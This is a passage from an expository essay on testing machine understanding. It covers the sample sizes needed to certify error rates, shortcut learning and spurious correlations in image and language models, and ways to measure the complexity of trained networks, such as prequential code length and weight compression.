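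Testing for so low a rate takes many questions. A system with rate $r$ gives $n$ answers in a row without a ridiculous one with probability $(1-r)^n$. For small $r$, this falls to 5% only when $n$ is about $3/r$. Certifying a limit of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes nearly 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous. If a mistake is so disastrous that only one in a million is tolerable, it takes about three million. The calculations of Leyton-Brown and Shoham show how much sooner a test settles the average score:

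| Questions | Lowest plausible true average, after scoring 0.9 | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers, after none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.003% |

If the passing grade is 0.7, an average of 0.9 on 100 questions is enough to show that the true average passes. The suggested rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for testing the average and 10,000 for testing the rate of ridiculous answers. Even three ridiculous answers in 10,000 would mean that more questions are needed, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.09%, above the limit of 0.05%. These figures come from the Chernoff bound, which is much tighter for rates near zero than Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about six million answers for the same limit.

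The answers also need grading. At $10 each, towards the lower end of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's range for human grading, 10,000 answers would cost $100,000 to grade. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the system.

### Explanations as a substitute for questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose using explanations to reduce the number of questions. If a system explains an answer with a definite procedure, such as a piece of code, the testers can give it credit for every question the procedure covers. In their example, half the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the system supplies a correct procedure for multiplication, all the remaining questions can be about literature. Uncertainty about literature affects only half the total, so the margins of error are half as wide.

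Without the explanation, halving the margin on the average score would take four times as many questions, because that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Halving the margin on the rate of ridiculous answers would take about twice as many. Roughly 3,000 good answers about literature could therefore replace the 6,000 answers on both subjects.

The saving depends on assuming, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge, that the system really used the procedure it gave and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Both assumptions are safe if the system answers by running the code it supplied, but much less safe if a language model only describes a method. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as types of rhyme, and then to use them. The models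 gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed to produce an example of it 40% of the time. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

The result is only indirect evidence against the assumptions, because a definition is not a full procedure and these models date from 2024 and early 2025. But newer models also have trouble monitoring their own work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave them problems set in imaginary worlds with different laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a mistake, the model did not detect it. So a model's report that it followed a method is weak evidence that it did.

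### A criterion with no pass mark

A quantitative definition of intelligence from 2026 avoids a pass mark by asking what happens as the problems get bigger. It defines the intelligence density of a system as

$$\mathcal{I}(n) = \frac{\log_2 N(n)}{C},$$

where $N(n)$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce for problems of size $n$, and $C$ is the length in bits of a description of the whole system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is little help in describing the other. The system "knows" its subject if $\mathcal{I}(n)$ grows without limit while $C$ stays the same.

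Multiplication is the main example. There are about $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, so $\log_2 N(n)$ is about $6.6n$. The school method needs only the single-digit products and some carrying rules, about 800 bits in all, however long the numbers are. The alternative is a table of every product, which takes 7 bits per product for one-digit numbers, 14 for two-digit numbers and 20 for three-digit numbers.

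| Digits in each number | Pairs | School method: bits | School method: density | Full table: bits | Full table: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 | 0.008 | 700 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 800 | 0.017 | 140,000 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.025 | 20,000,000 | 0.000001 |

For one-digit numbers, the table is shorter than the school method and has a higher density. But as the number of digits grows, the school method's density rises in proportion, while the table's falls towards zero. To count, a method doesn't have to reach a particular density or be the shortest. An 8,000-bit version of the school method would have a tenth of the density for any number of digits, but its density would still grow without limit.

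This separates a method from a lookup table without an arbitrary number, but it works best for tasks that have a natural size. Numbers can always have more digits, but it is unclear what a larger version of telling cows from camels would be. Testing also has to stop at some size, and the 2026 proposal recommends one too large for the system to have memorised the answers. Choosing that size requires a judgement about how much the system could have memorised.

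Accuracy also makes a threshold necessary again. The density counts both right and wrong outputs, and the proposal treats correctness separately. Suppose a system uses the school method but gets one in 1,000 single-digit products wrong. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 100 of these products, and all of them will be right about 90% of the time. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000, and all of them will be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. The system's density still grows without limit, so anyone who denies that it knows multiplication has to say how many errors are too many.

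The proposal is also explicitly about knowing, and it reserves "understanding" for the ability to construct and modify such methods. A fixed network that multiplied perfectly would therefore know multiplication without necessarily understanding it.

### Arbitrary cut-offs and degrees of understanding

With τ at 97%, a hypothesis with an accuracy of 96.9% fails and one with 97.1% passes. They differ by only two pictures in a thousand, which seems too small a difference to mark where understanding begins. A natural reply is that understanding comes in degrees, and that a threshold only fixes when to use the word. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) argues similarly that a student who no longer counts as understanding by a more demanding standard has not lost any understanding. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) includes degrees in its definition, by which a machine understands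 a statement to the degree that it passes five tests. These include checking the statement, deriving consequences from it and refusing questions beyond what the machine covers.

The reply works well for accuracy alone, where a small change in the score means a small change in degree, but less well for the simplest hypothesis. Raising τ from 94.9% to 95.1% changes the simplest hypothesis from the 20-bit background rule to the 200-bit shape rule, so a network that uses the background goes from meeting the standard exactly to failing it.

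A graded version could drop τ and use the whole rate-distortion curve, which gives the shortest length at every level of accuracy. But the curve doesn't rank the shape rule against the background rule, because for each of them, no candidate is both shorter and at least as accurate. To say which network understands more, we would have to decide how many extra bits a gain in accuracy is worth. If accuracy always comes first, the shape rule ranks higher and simplicity only breaks ties. If brevity can make up for errors, we have to choose how much brevity offsets an error, and that choice can be criticised as arbitrary, just as τ was.

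## Why high test accuracy does not reveal spurious correlations

A higher accuracy threshold excludes a shortcut only if the shortcut scores lower than the intended rule on pictures from the test source. In the animal-picture example, the background rule scores lower than the shape rule because some animals appear against unusual backgrounds. The rarer these pictures are, the closer the two scores are, and the harder it is to tell from a network's score which rule it follows.

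### Hypotheses that almost never disagree

Take two hypotheses, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let $p$ be the probability that they give different answers to an input from the source $P$. On every other input they are right together or wrong together. Only the disagreements can make their accuracies differ, so

$$|R_P(h_1) - R_P(h_2)| \leq p.$$

A single test example misses the disagreements with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent examples all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$.

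Suppose that only one animal in 10,000 stands on unusual ground, that the shape rule never errs, and that the background rule errs on exactly those animals. Then $p$ is 0.0001. A test set of 10,000 pictures contains no such animal with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%, and in that case the two rules give the same answer on every picture. Otherwise the test set usually contains one or two of these animals. Each one lowers the background rule's accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which a researcher could easily attribute to a wrong label. A test set needs about 30,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

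If the ground agrees with the label every time, $p$ is zero. The background rule then has a true risk of zero, passes any accuracy threshold, and gives the same answers as the shape rule on every test set from that source. A bigger test set or a different score cannot distinguish the two rules, because every score depends only on the answers and the labels. If understanding is defined as the shortest hypothesis that generalises, only length can decide between them. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes the same point about the usual split into training and test data, since the shortcut is equally present in both parts.

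A small $p$ in one source does not limit $p$ in another, so the two rules can still score very differently on a new collection. But this does not show that high-scoring networks use shortcuts. A network that classifies by shape gets the same score as one that classifies by the ground, so the score is not evidence of which rule a network uses.

### Stars, moons and collages

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and illustrates it with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all fit these pictures. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When stars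 and moons appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had been relying on location.

An ordinary test excludes some bad rules, such as those that fit the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same source. Both shortcuts and the intended rule pass it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's rate of the disease.

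Researchers can misread animal behaviour in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They therefore adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903, and argue that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results. This is sensible advice about the burden of proof, but it is itself a preference for the simpler explanation, and following it does not establish that the network uses the shortcut.

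Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad study the same problem, which they call underspecification, in *Predicting is not Understanding*. A task is underspecified if several models have indistinguishable accuracy on data from the training source but differ in some other property that matters, such as accuracy on data from other sources. Teney and colleagues measure underspecification by the share of the hypothesis class made up of models that have low error on the training and validation data but make different predictions out of distribution.

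Their controlled experiment uses collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles predict the label perfectly. One class, for example, always has a handwritten zero, a zero as its house number, a pullover and a car. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still predicts the label, and the other three are random.

| Tile that still predicts the label | Standard training | Best of eight varied networks | Training on this condition directly |
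|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 50.0% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Standard training produced a network that used only the digit, so it performed at chance on the other three test sets. Teney and colleagues obtained the varied networks by training eight together and penalising any two that responded to the same small changes in the input. The results show that standard training had ignored usable information in the other tiles. A test set of ordinary collages would not have revealed this, because all four tiles always agree in them.

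The collages are artificial, but Teney and colleagues found a similar problem in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images in which a network has to identify tumours. The training and test images come from different hospitals, and accuracy at the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones. The best networks from their method classified 81.6% of the test hospitals' images correctly, compared with 68.4% after standard training, but picking out the best ones required labelled images from new hospitals. Fewer than 1,000 were enough to rank the networks almost perfectly.

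Networks can keep nearly the same ranking when the test data come from a new source, as they did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set. Teney and colleagues accept that ordinary scores may be a useful heuristic because of regularities in real data, but say nobody yet understands how far this heuristic can be trusted.

### Shortcuts in language models

Models that judge film reviews by the actors they mention are a much-cited example. In the best-measured case, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the name of one of two actors into 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

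They then took about 10,000 test reviews and gave each one three versions, with the original actor, the "good" actor or the "bad" actor.

| Review | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. An imperfect correlation also lowered accuracy. In another run, each name was in only 0.1% of the reviews, or about 25, and a fifth of those had the opposite label, but the misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

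An ordinary test would not have revealed any of this. If the names were as rare in the test reviews as in the training reviews, ignoring them would change the model's answers on at most 0.3% of the test reviews, so its accuracy would change by at most 0.3 percentage points. The names would also always match the right label in such a test, so the shortcut would, if anything, raise the score.

Because Eshuijs and colleagues planted the correlation, their experiment shows how little it takes to create a shortcut, but not how often models learn one from unaltered reviews. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives an example that nobody planted. A simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word gave "spielberg" one of its largest positive weights. Using real names also complicates the planted experiments, because a language model may already associate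 them with good or bad films. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points this out while reusing the set-up with Morgan Freeman as the positive name and Adam Sandler as the negative one.

Models can also use sentence structure as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, its own grammatical pattern. The largest model scored 0.94 when a question used the familiar pattern and 0.40 when it used a pattern from another subject. When they kept the pattern but replaced words with their opposites, so that the question no longer asked for the fact (their example is "Where is Paris undefined?"), the model still gave the original answer at a rate of 0.93. The rate fell to 0.13 with random words in the same pattern, so the model did not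 depend on grammar alone.

Shaib and colleagues found more mixed results in models they did not retrain. OLMo-2's score on a test of sentiment in short messages fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the pattern came from another subject. Llama-4-Maverick's score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. Neither model is recent, and these results do not show how common the problem is in current models.

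Shortcuts can also arise from the way people collect data. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that saw only the article's subject heading had a perfect F1 score of 1.000, because the real and fake articles had no headings in common. The F1 score combines the share of fake articles that a classifier catches with the share of the articles it flags that are actually fake. Verma then removed the headings, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, and a simple word-counting classifier still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well only lowered the score to 0.926, because the remaining signal was house style, spread over very many words.

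A larger model, DistilBERT, scored 0.9995 on validation data from the same topics, but on new topics it lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks articles. The simple classifier lost 5.2 points. On LIAR, a separate collection of political claims, every model performed close to chance. The LIAR result is weaker evidence because the dataset consists of short claims, not news articles, and a classifier that had learned something useful about articles might still fail on them.

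A model may not use a correlation that is present in its training data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents that could search the web or run code, and added a meaningless marker to some of the training questions. When the marker had accompanied factual questions, which need searches, adding it to school mathematics problems raised needless searches by 39.2 points. When markers had accompanied mathematics questions, adding them to factual questions hardly ever led the agents to run code needlessly, even though the training data was equally imbalanced. Finding out whether a model relies on a feature therefore requires testing the model as well as the data.

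### Accuracy on the worst-served group

One such test divides the examples into groups and reports the worst-group accuracy, $\min_g A_g$, where $A_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$. For cows and camels on grass and sand there are four groups, one for each combination of animal and ground. A rule that uses only the background classifies every cow on sand as a camel, so its worst-group accuracy is zero however rare such cows are, provided that the test contains some.

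Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set to study spurious correlations in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

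| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Minimising the worst group's error, with the same kind of penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The second and third networks differ by less than one point in average accuracy but by more than 63 points in worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy would select the first network, although the third is much better in its worst group. The pattern also appears in a collection of celebrity faces, where a network that sorted people by hair colour scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

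The first network's average is also higher than the 95% that a rule using only the background would get. So a score above the strength of the correlation does not show that a network does not use the background, because the network may combine the background with features of the bird.

This test requires researchers to suspect a particular feature in advance and to record it for every test example. They also need enough examples in each group. If 1% of a 10,000-picture test set shows cows on sand, the accuracy for that group is measured on only 100 pictures, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points. The Waterbirds test set solves this by splitting each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds. If the correlation is perfect in the source, the groups that break it are empty, and someone has to find or create pictures for them.

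A low worst-group score also does not show what caused it. The standard network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its poor result on new pictures may be partly due to having so few examples of that kind. A network with a high score can still rely on a feature that nobody used to define the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups, which in Waterbirds meant altering the mix of species. One training method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than competing methods on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% after the change.

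### Test sets that break the correlation

Researchers can also build a test in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label, as in the collages and the film reviews. Changing only one feature of an example gives the clearest result. If the model classifies a review differently when only the actor's name changes, the name caused the difference. The rarity of a group in training cannot explain it, because the test compares two versions of the same review.

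Knowing which feature to change is difficult. In the stars and moons example, moving the shapes exposes a network that relies on location, but a network that counts white pixels would still do well because the moons would still be smaller. Varying the sizes would expose that network. Each test rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it, and Teney and colleagues warn that even high out-of-distribution accuracy can be accidental.

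*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of the search. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a particular label. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some examples without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

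This method was applied to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, and the edits confirmed that the model BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. On film reviews, the method found no shortcut that the model used. The method doesn't require a person to name the feature, but it can only find patterns that a language model generates and that a short piece of code can detect.

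A network can be stable under such edits without using the right feature, since a model that always gives the same answer is also stable. *PragMatch* (2026) tested whether models that read both images and text can detect sarcasm in the relation between a picture and its caption. Inserting a few words cut one model's accuracy on one type of pair from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%. Words that suggest sarcasm had little effect on two other models because they answered "not sarcastic" to almost everything.

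### Shuffling one feature at a time

If the features are recorded separately, as in a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, a simpler method is to shuffle the values in only one column of the test data and measure how far accuracy falls. Statisticians call this fall the feature's permutation importance.

Suppose pictures come from a source with equal numbers of cows and camels, where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and a table records the ground and the animal's outline for each picture. A network that uses only the ground and a network that uses only the outline both score 100% on the test set. Randomly shuffling the ground column gives about half the animals the wrong ground, so the first network's accuracy falls to about 50%, while the second's does not change. The shuffle distinguishes the two networks because it creates combinations that the source does not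 contain, such as cows on sand.

Researchers can shuffle each column in turn without knowing which feature is spurious, but this requires data that is already divided into meaningful columns. Shuffling a photograph one pixel at a time reveals almost nothing about whether the model relies on the ground. Somebody first has to separate the animal from its surroundings, which again means deciding what to look for.

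The method can also miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose every cow in the source appears with grass, a fence and a cloudy sky, camels never do, and a network takes a majority vote among these three cues. Shuffling any one cue across the pictures has no effect, because the other two still form a majority. Each cue therefore has an importance of zero, even though the network uses nothing else. Shuffling all three together would lower accuracy to about 50%, but a researcher has to know to group them.

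Shuffling also produces impossible examples. If age and height are separate columns, some infants will end up two metres tall, and the network's mistakes on these examples may have little to do with how it makes predictions for real patients.

### Inspecting the computation

Researchers with access to a network's weights can try to find the shortcut inside it. Eshuijs and colleagues ran their model on a review twice, once with a planted name and once with a neutral one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and checked which of them changed the answer. The values that mattered most came from a few attention heads in the model's last layers. Attention heads are components that move information from one word's position to another, and these heads detected the name and shifted the answer towards the label associated with it.

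Two further experiments support this account. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied only the values from this pathway into reviews with neutral names, they reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching the heads off reduced the average damage from misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. The heads therefore cause much of the shortcut's effect, but a substantial part comes from elsewhere.

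Eshuijs and colleagues had planted the names themselves, so they knew what to look for, and this made the search much easier. They also used their findings to build a method that scores each word in a review and does not require the shortcut to be specified in advance. On unaltered reviews, it picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut, but they tested it systematically only on actors' names. They acknowledge that other shortcuts may work differently.

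Finding a sensible mechanism in a network does not rule out a shortcut alongside it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One pathway goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but there is also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. They also report that twenty searches of GPT-2 for a set of components sufficient for a task found several sets with little overlap. Researchers who stop at the first adequate explanation may therefore miss the pathway that produces the model's next answer.

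Some methods of inspecting a model fail to detect errors caused by spurious correlations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted links between surnames and personal details in a model's training data. The model then confidently gave false answers based on these links. Probes, which are meant to detect errors from a model's internal state, failed to identify these answers as false. A probe that relies on signs of uncertainty will miss errors the model makes confidently.

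### Disagreement about what counts as spurious

All these tests can show that a network uses a feature. They do not show that it should not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers rarely apply the statistical definition, on which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Instead, they object to a correlation for one of four reasons:

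- It is irrelevant to the task.
- It does not hold on new data.
- A person would not use it.
- Using it causes harm.

All four criteria could apply to the metal token in the X-rays, but often a correlation meets only some of them. Abusive messages online mention some minority groups unusually often, so a filter that treats the names of those groups as a sign of abuse may be using a stable correlation, but it will also block harmless messages about them. Conversely, a network might detect a disease from a pattern that no doctor has noticed. The pattern is spurious by the third criterion, but a hospital might want the network because it finds patterns that doctors miss.

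Whether a correlation holds on new data depends on which new data are used, even though this requirement seems the most objective of the four. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious, because each fails under some distribution. Formal definitions can also be too broad. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as any case in which an attribute changes the probability of a label in the training data. Taken literally, this makes the word "masterpiece" spurious in a film review, and judging that it is not requires some other criterion.

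Whether a correlation is a shortcut or legitimate evidence can depend on the task, even when the data are the same. The name "spielberg" is a poor basis for judging whether a reviewer liked a film, because a reviewer can dislike a Spielberg film. But it may be one of the best clues available for predicting how many people will buy tickets.

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on who is judging it. They are right insofar as the judgement depends on the purpose someone chooses for the model, but once the task and the conditions of use are fixed, there is less room for opinion. For example, we can use pictures from a particular farm to check whether grass still predicts cows there.

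## Measuring the complexity of a trained network

The 20 bits for the background rule and the 200 bits for the shape rule in the animal-picture example were made up. Applying the definition to a real trained network means turning its thousands or billions of weights into a value for $C(h)$.

The complexity of a trained network is hard to measure because $C(h)$ is a property of the function the network computes, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. If a function has only a few possible inputs, researchers can list its output for every input and compress the list, as they do to compute the Lempel-Ziv complexity of Boolean functions. A network that classifies photographs has far too many possible inputs for this. Most measures therefore start from the weights, the course of training, or the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs.

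### Counting the weights

The number of weights is the easiest measure to obtain, and it works fairly well for simple curve fitting but badly for neural networks. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* compares a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points with a network of 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits. We should expect the polynomial to do very badly on new points, but the network does well on new pictures, and adding weights usually improves it. The number of weights also stays the same throughout training, yet as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), something must change as the network goes from guessing to predicting its training data well.

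A single weight can also be enough to fit any labels at all. Take the hypotheses that answer "cow" when $\sin(\omega x)$ is positive and "camel" when it is negative, where $\omega$ is the only weight. Number the pictures from 1 to $n$, and let the input for picture $i$ be $x_i = 2^{-i}$. For any list of labels, set

$$\omega = \pi\Big(1 + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{picture } i \text{ is a camel}} 2^i\Big).$$

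This works because of how the terms in $\omega x_j$ add up for any picture $j$. Each camel with a higher number than $j$ adds an even multiple of $\pi$, which leaves the sine unchanged. If picture $j$ is itself a camel, it adds exactly $\pi$, which reverses the sign. The remaining terms add up to more than zero and less than $\pi$, so the sine is positive for cows and negative for camels. With four pictures, of which the first and third are camels, $\omega$ is $11\pi$. The four values of $\omega x$ are $5.5\pi$, $2.75\pi$, $1.375\pi$ and $0.6875\pi$, and their sines are negative, positive, negative and positive.

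This family is as simple as possible when measured by its number of weights, since it has only one. But fitting 1,000 arbitrary labels can take a value of $\omega/\pi$ with 1,001 binary digits, or about 300 decimal digits. The digits of the weight then encode the labels, so describing the hypothesis takes no fewer bits than listing the labels.

### Adding up the sizes of the weights

Another common measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so networks with a small norm are easy to obtain. However, the norm can change while the function stays the same. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies its input by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by 3. The squares of its two weights add up to 13. With weights of 20 and 0.3, the unit computes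 the same function, but the squares add up to about 400. DeMoss and colleagues similarly point out that a network whose weights are all 10 has ten times the norm of one whose weights are all 1, although both are very easy to describe.

A small weight can also hold a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* compares 0.1 with 0.02234. The second is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes far more bits to write than 1/10. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay store information in the low-order digits of their weights.

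### Prequential code length

Prequential coding avoids having to describe the weights. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the 1,000 animal pictures, but only the sender has the labels. Both also have the same untrained network and the same training program, including its random numbers. The sender transmits the labels one at a time:

1. The untrained network gives a probability to each possible label of the first picture. The sender encodes the correct label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave it.
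2. The receiver decodes the label. Both sides now train their networks on this one example and obtain identical networks.
3. The sender encodes the second label with the new network's probabilities, both sides retrain on two examples, and so on.

If $p_{i-1}$ denotes the probabilities from the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples, the whole message has length

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

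At the end the receiver has all the labels and can also produce the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a single weight. Had the receiver owned the final network from the start, the labels would have taken only $\sum_i -\log_2 p_n(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. The difference is the price of the network:

$$C_{\text{preq}} = L_{\text{preq}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_n(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Training usually minimises this same $-\log p$, so the extra code length is the extra loss accumulated before the network converges, which is when further examples stop improving it.

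Retraining after every label would be slow, so in practice people retrain the network after each block of labels. In this invented example, the final network needs 0.1 bits per label on both old and new pictures.

| Labels sent | Examples already learned | Bits per label | Bits sent | Bits above the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 90 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 |
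| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 40 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | | | 280 | 180 |

The message takes 280 bits, of which 100 would have been necessary anyway, so the network's hypothesis accounts for the other 180. The hypothesis would take more bits if the network needed more examples to reach the same final rate.

Memorisation does not shorten the message, because the network has to predict each label before it has seen it. If coin tosses decide the 1,000 labels, the message takes at least about 1,000 bits however well the network memorises the past ones. The network's measured complexity then depends on how we measure the final loss. If we use the loss on the 1,000 labels it has memorised, the loss is zero and the formula gives a complexity of 1,000 bits, which counts everything the network has stored. If we use the loss on new pictures, which is still one bit per label, the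 formula gives zero, because it then counts only what helps the network to predict new labels.

The main weakness of prequential length is that it depends on the training run as well as the function learned. Two networks that compute the same function will have different prequential lengths if they learned it at different speeds. The length also depends on the order of the examples and the network's initial weights. A network that has already trained on thousands of animal outlines may need only a few labels to learn the shape rule, which makes that rule look very short. This dependence is useful for predicting which feature a particular network will learn, but it means that prequential length does not give a single value of $C(h)$.

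### Compressing the weights up to a tolerated loss

The size of a compressed file of the weights, plus the fixed length of the program that unpacks and runs it, is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's function. Ordinary file compression gives a very loose limit because the weights start as random numbers and much of that randomness remains after training. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training.

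They solve this by discarding detail the network can do without. They first simplify each table of weights with low-rank approximation. A table with 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 entries, but if 10 basic patterns are enough to rebuild it approximately, 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 numbers can replace it. Next they round the numbers to a coarse grid. If the loss on the training data has changed by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they compress the result with the program bzip2 and record the size. They search over many combinations of approximation and rounding and keep the smallest file. This is the rate-distortion idea again, with the loss as the measure of distortion, and it compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than naive methods.

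The result depends on the tolerance and on the quality of the search. Most of the published curves use $\varepsilon = 1$, which is loose, since guessing at random among the 113 possible answers in these experiments gives a loss of about 4.7 nats. The overall pattern was the same at other tolerances. But when DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and for two of the four tasks this weaker compression hid the changes in complexity during training in networks trained with weight decay.

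Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimate the complexity of the weights with a lookup table instead of a file compressor. They round each weight to a whole number with a fixed number of binary digits, for example eight. The first digits of all the weights form one grid of zeros and ones, the second digits form another, and so on. They cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks and look up each block in the table. The table comes from running huge numbers of very small programs and counting how often each block appeared as output. A block that many programs produce counts as simple. They then divide the total complexity of the blocks by the total for random weights, so a ratio of 1 means the method found no structure.

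In five image classifiers, only the first five of each weight's 16 digits were noticeably less complex than random digits. Rounding the weights to between four and six digits reduced accuracy only slightly, which also supports the view that most of the remaining digits are noise. However, the method detects only structure that fits in a small block.

### The linear mapping number

The linear mapping number measures a network's complexity by how much its output bends, without using its weights. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) starts from the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. The number of regions is therefore a natural measure of complexity, and the linear mapping number extends this measure to networks whose output curves smoothly.

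To compute it, one takes two inputs and moves from one to the other in a straight line, in 20 equal steps. If the outputs also change along a straight line, the pair has a connectivity of 1. If they trace a symmetric arch, it has a connectivity of 0. In between, the connectivity is the squared correlation between the output and the distance travelled, averaged over the outputs. Doing this for all pairs of $N$ inputs gives an $N \times N$ table. Let $\tilde\lambda_1, \dots, \tilde\lambda_N$ be the sizes of its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. Then

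$$\text{LMN} = 2^{S}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log_2 \tilde\lambda_i.$$

If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with connectivity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the result is 3. For two inputs with connectivity $r$, the scaled eigenvalues are $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$. The result is 1 if $r = 1$, about 1.75 if $r = 0.5$, and 2 if $r = 0$.

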